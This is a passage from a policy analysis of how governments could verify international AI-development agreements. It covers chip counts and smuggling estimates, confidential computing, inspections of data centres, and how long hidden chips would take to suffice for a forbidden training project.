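Governments could also become willing too late. Harack and colleagues think serious work would have to begin at least a year, and perhaps a few years, before full-scale checking. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) find that the vast majority of the methods they survey need years of research first. If an AI accident frightened governments into signing a treaty, they would have few ways to check compliance unless somebody had already started the work.

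In August 2026 a monitoring agreement between the United States and China was still hypothetical. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an analysis for the defence website War on the Rocks, describes a modest version. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it, so both could keep developing AI without being taken by surprise. Daley acknowledges assuming, without showing, that some deal of this kind would suit both governments.

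It might not suit them, because a government that believes a small lead in AI will become a permanent one loses a great deal by warning its rival. Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control gives an idea of how much this matters. In the earlier example of a deal that saved 10, inspections could keep the Prover honest when successful cheating was worth 60. If it were worth more than 110, even certain detection would not be enough, so better verification technology could not solve the problem.

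### Access to the hardware

Both Oxford schemes need inspectors to examine A's hardware and keep monitoring it. If A shuts them out, it may keep sending cryptographic commitments, but B will no longer know whether they cover everything A's chips are doing. For example, every commitment could be genuine while forbidden work used a recently added cable that the commitments didn't cover.

Harack and colleagues expect inspections to be tolerable, because a person walking through a data centre sees little except the layout, racks and cables, which B sent the inspector to look at. They also advise governments to keep AI chips away from other military equipment. Their reasoning is convincing for a commercial data centre, but less so for a military one, because its location may be the main secret.

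Counting chips can also go wrong. Nvidia's audits of its own customers, which help to enforce American export controls, are a rough precedent. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found about 86,000 when it audited the company in late 2025. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had checked more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

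In another case, alleged smugglers used a hair dryer to peel the labels off real Nvidia servers and stuck them on dummies to fool compliance officers, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. This was like filling A's canisters with dummies. An inspector who only read labels would miss the swap, but one who timed each server on a difficult calculation would probably catch it. Treaty inspectors could demand such a test more easily than a supplier can, but they might face a government, which has more resources than a smuggling ring.

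### A computer that neither side can break into

Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that confidential computing on existing AI chips was secure enough against a well-resourced state. They called a computing centre that both sides could trust "a tall order". Nearly two years later, Daley wrote that it "remains conjecture" whether monitors could separate proof of compliance from a state's secrets while a hostile government was trying to obtain those secrets. Neither work reports a test of a particular chip, so these are reasons for doubt rather than evidence that the schemes would fail.

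If confidential computing alone proved insecure, the network recorders might replace it. If nobody could secure the neutral data centre, which both schemes need, A would probably refuse to submit its military models. But a treaty might still cover commercial models, whose owners have less to lose from a leak.

Governments could also fall back on cruder checks. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128 and limiting how much data can enter or leave each group. The chips could still be used to answer users' questions, but the groups could not efficiently exchange the updates needed to train a large model together. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to see any code. As distributed training methods improve, however, they need to exchange less data, so the limit would have to become tighter until it interfered with ordinary use.

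Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe cutting the power to a whole data centre as a last resort. An inspector can confirm that chips are off without learning anything about the models that ran on them. So if the neutral data centre failed completely, governments could still check some agreements, but only ones that require them to stop using their chips.

### How many chips are missing?

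Accounting for chips limits a secret project only if inspectors know roughly how many chips exist, and Harack and colleagues warn that secret production would make the inspectors' count wrong. That danger still looks small in 2026. Koopmanschap and Barten think a hidden factory for the most advanced AI chips is infeasible today because it would have to be very large and complex.

Chips from known factories are more worrying, because some of them go missing. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. They expect further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. These figures are probably in *H100-equivalents*, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's 5 million H100-equivalents at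 about a quarter of the world total.

Most of the missing million may not be hidden. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The other owners include many small ones that outsiders have never listed. The total is also uncertain, because estimates of the chips that Google designs for itself range from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a gap larger than the missing million. Governments could count chips more accurately than outside researchers. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have inspectors obtain several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors. Those records would show how many chips exist and who first bought them, but not necessarily where the chips are now.

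Smuggling is a better guide to how many chips somebody has deliberately hidden. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3 per cent of the world's stock. It bases one estimate on alleged diversions, which total nearly 300,000, and another on the number of dealers in China and how much each sells. The overall figure is very uncertain, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling is discovered.

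Other estimates differ even more. An Nvidia spokesperson quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* put diversion at less than half of one per cent "in recent court cases". Court cases cover only detected smuggling, so that figure is closer to a minimum than a best estimate. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to between 1.5 and 2.1 million chips, depending on the model.

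Trade statistics give independent evidence that a lot of hardware is diverted. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China. Treaty inspectors could compare records in the same way.

The Chinese government could find smuggled chips and declare them under a treaty, but American inspectors would find it hard to check the declaration. If China declared 300,000, the declaration could be complete, since that figure is at the lower end of Epoch AI's range, or it could leave out more than half of the smuggled chips.

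### When would the missing chips be enough?

Whether missing chips matter depends on what somebody could do with them. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the world has 10 million AI chips and inspectors cannot account for 2 per cent, so that 200,000 are hidden. A forbidden project needs 600,000 chips today, but better algorithms cut the number threefold each year. If $N$ is the number needed today, $H$ is the number hidden and $f$ is the yearly factor, the hidden chips will be enough after

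$$t = \frac{\ln(N/H)}{\ln f}$$

years. Here that is $\ln 3 / \ln 3$, or one year.

By the same formula, the treaty would keep the project out of reach for five years only if inspectors missed no more than about 2,500 chips (600,000 ÷ 3⁵), or one in 4,000.

Some of these invented figures have real counterparts. The world's actual stock is about twice the invented figure, and Epoch AI estimates smuggling at about 3 per cent of that actual stock. The threefold fall is close to the estimate that Harack and colleagues cite, a halving every eight months, or 2.8-fold a year. Nobody can give a true figure for the forbidden project until a treaty defines what it forbids. For comparison, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for research, training and services combined at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

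The table shows how many months after the end of 2025 each number of hidden chips would become enough, if the number needed halves every eight months. The smallest number is 0.5 per cent of the world's stock, one million is Koopmanschap and Barten's figure, and the others are the low, middle and high points of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Project that needed 600,000 | Project that needed 1.7 million |
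|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 21 months | 33 months |
| 290,000 | 8 months | 20 months |
| 660,000 | Already enough | 11 months |
| 1 million | Already enough | 6 months |
| 1.6 million | Already enough | Under 1 month |

On the middle estimate of smuggling, the hidden chips would now be able to do as much as OpenAI's whole fleet could a year ago. That is too pessimistic as a forecast, because it assumes that a single project controls every smuggled chip, when the chips belong to many companies that are using them. A government could seize hundreds of thousands of chips, but that would be hard to do secretly.

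Other things could slow the cheater. Old chips break and are hard to replace under a treaty that tracks new ones. Spreading a project over many small sites makes it less efficient, and if that cut the chips' useful output to a third, the cheater in the first example would have to wait another year. Restricting research into algorithms might slow the fall in the number of chips needed, though such research is much harder to monitor than a data centre.

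A patient cheater could move faster than the table suggests, because 200,000 chips can do roughly as much calculation in a year as 600,000 do in four months. The estimate also depends on when the accounting starts. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. If 2 per cent of a stock growing at that rate kept going missing, the gap in the first example would close in a little over six months instead of a year.

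Inspectors could look for the buildings that house hidden chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks odd on such a small building. A site with 1,000 needs only chillers like those on hospitals and hotels, and 100 would fit in a 12-metre container. They cite a test in which software examining satellite pictures recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody in the test was trying to hide a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

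In the first example, the cheater could put the 200,000 chips in 200 buildings of 1,000 each. If distributed training works as well as Harack and colleagues assume, this would reduce efficiency only slightly. This pessimistic assumption makes the result depend more heavily on their favourable assumption about the stock of chips.

### Why other studies reach different answers

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for controlling AI chips, including the Oxford study, Scher and Thiergart's report, a 2024 survey by Akash Wasil and colleagues, and a 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues that sets out six layers of verification. These four all include inspectors in data centres, surprise inspections, a register of chip locations, satellites, and protection for whistleblowers.

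Wasil and colleagues' survey is the earliest of the four and relies on the most traditional methods. In the comparison, it is the only one that doesn't include monitoring devices on or beside the chips, though it includes financial intelligence and efforts to detect illegal chip sales. Most of its methods could therefore work without new hardware, but they would reveal less about what a declared chip was computing.

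Scher and Thiergart think that governments could probably verify many agreements on AI "even if it is needed very soon", whereas Harack and colleagues rate rules for data centres as unverifiable in 2025. They differ less about technology than about which inspections governments would accept. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments with enough political will would accept more intrusive inspections to make up for missing technology. Inspectors could count chips, install cameras and perhaps get temporary access to code. Harack and colleagues want checks that armies and intelligence agencies would accept, which require secret-protecting equipment that isn't ready yet. Both could be right if a treaty began with commercial data centres and added military ones later.

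Baker and colleagues' layers would help most if they failed independently. If six independent layers each had a 40 per cent chance of catching a violation, together they would catch it 95 per cent of the time. But if four of the layers cover only registered chips, a project using unregistered chips would face just the other two, and the chance of catching it would drop to 64 per cent. Adding more monitoring devices to registered chips would not raise that chance.

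Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic about finding hidden chips than the other studies are, because they consider what happens as a dangerous project needs fewer chips. They conclude that finding hidden chips will become infeasible before tracking new chips or monitoring known ones does. Yet they are more optimistic about politics than Harack and colleagues, since they leave out legal and commercial obstacles and do not work out how two rivals would check each other.

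Only two of the eight proposals, Wasil and colleagues' survey and the 2025 draft treaty, include a way to detect illegal chip sales. The draft treaty needs this most, because it would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. That threshold is about 600 times smaller than the sites that satellites can reliably find.

### Does checking AI have to reveal too much?

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe raised a more basic objection in their 2023 article *Dual Use Deception*, where they argued that arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is part of ordinary industry. Daley gives their example of a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Inspectors who looked closely enough to tell which could also learn a company's trade secrets. AI data centres present the same difficulty.

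Harack and colleagues reply that sceptics who thought AI verification was politically infeasible, including Vaynman and Volpe, had not considered privacy-protecting technology. That is a good answer to the claim that inspection *must* expose secrets, but only if the chips and the neutral data centre are secure.

Daley adds that even a narrow report can reveal sensitive information. A series of reports from A's data centres could show how often A runs experiments, and gaps in the series could show when its equipment breaks down. B could store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. Fearing this, A might offer less data, which would leave B less certain and make B ask for more. Improvements in AI could therefore make monitoring more accurate but an agreement harder to reach.

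Engineers can fix some of these leaks. For example, A could send commitments on a fixed schedule whether or not its chips were busy, so that the timing revealed nothing. Other leaks may turn up only when someone tries to exploit them. Daley therefore wants governments, companies and independent scientists to test what monitoring systems detect and what they reveal before negotiators commit themselves to positions. An international group of seismologists spent two decades on similar work for the nuclear test ban. At the rate of progress Harack and colleagues cite, the compute needed for a given AI model would halve thirty times in that period.
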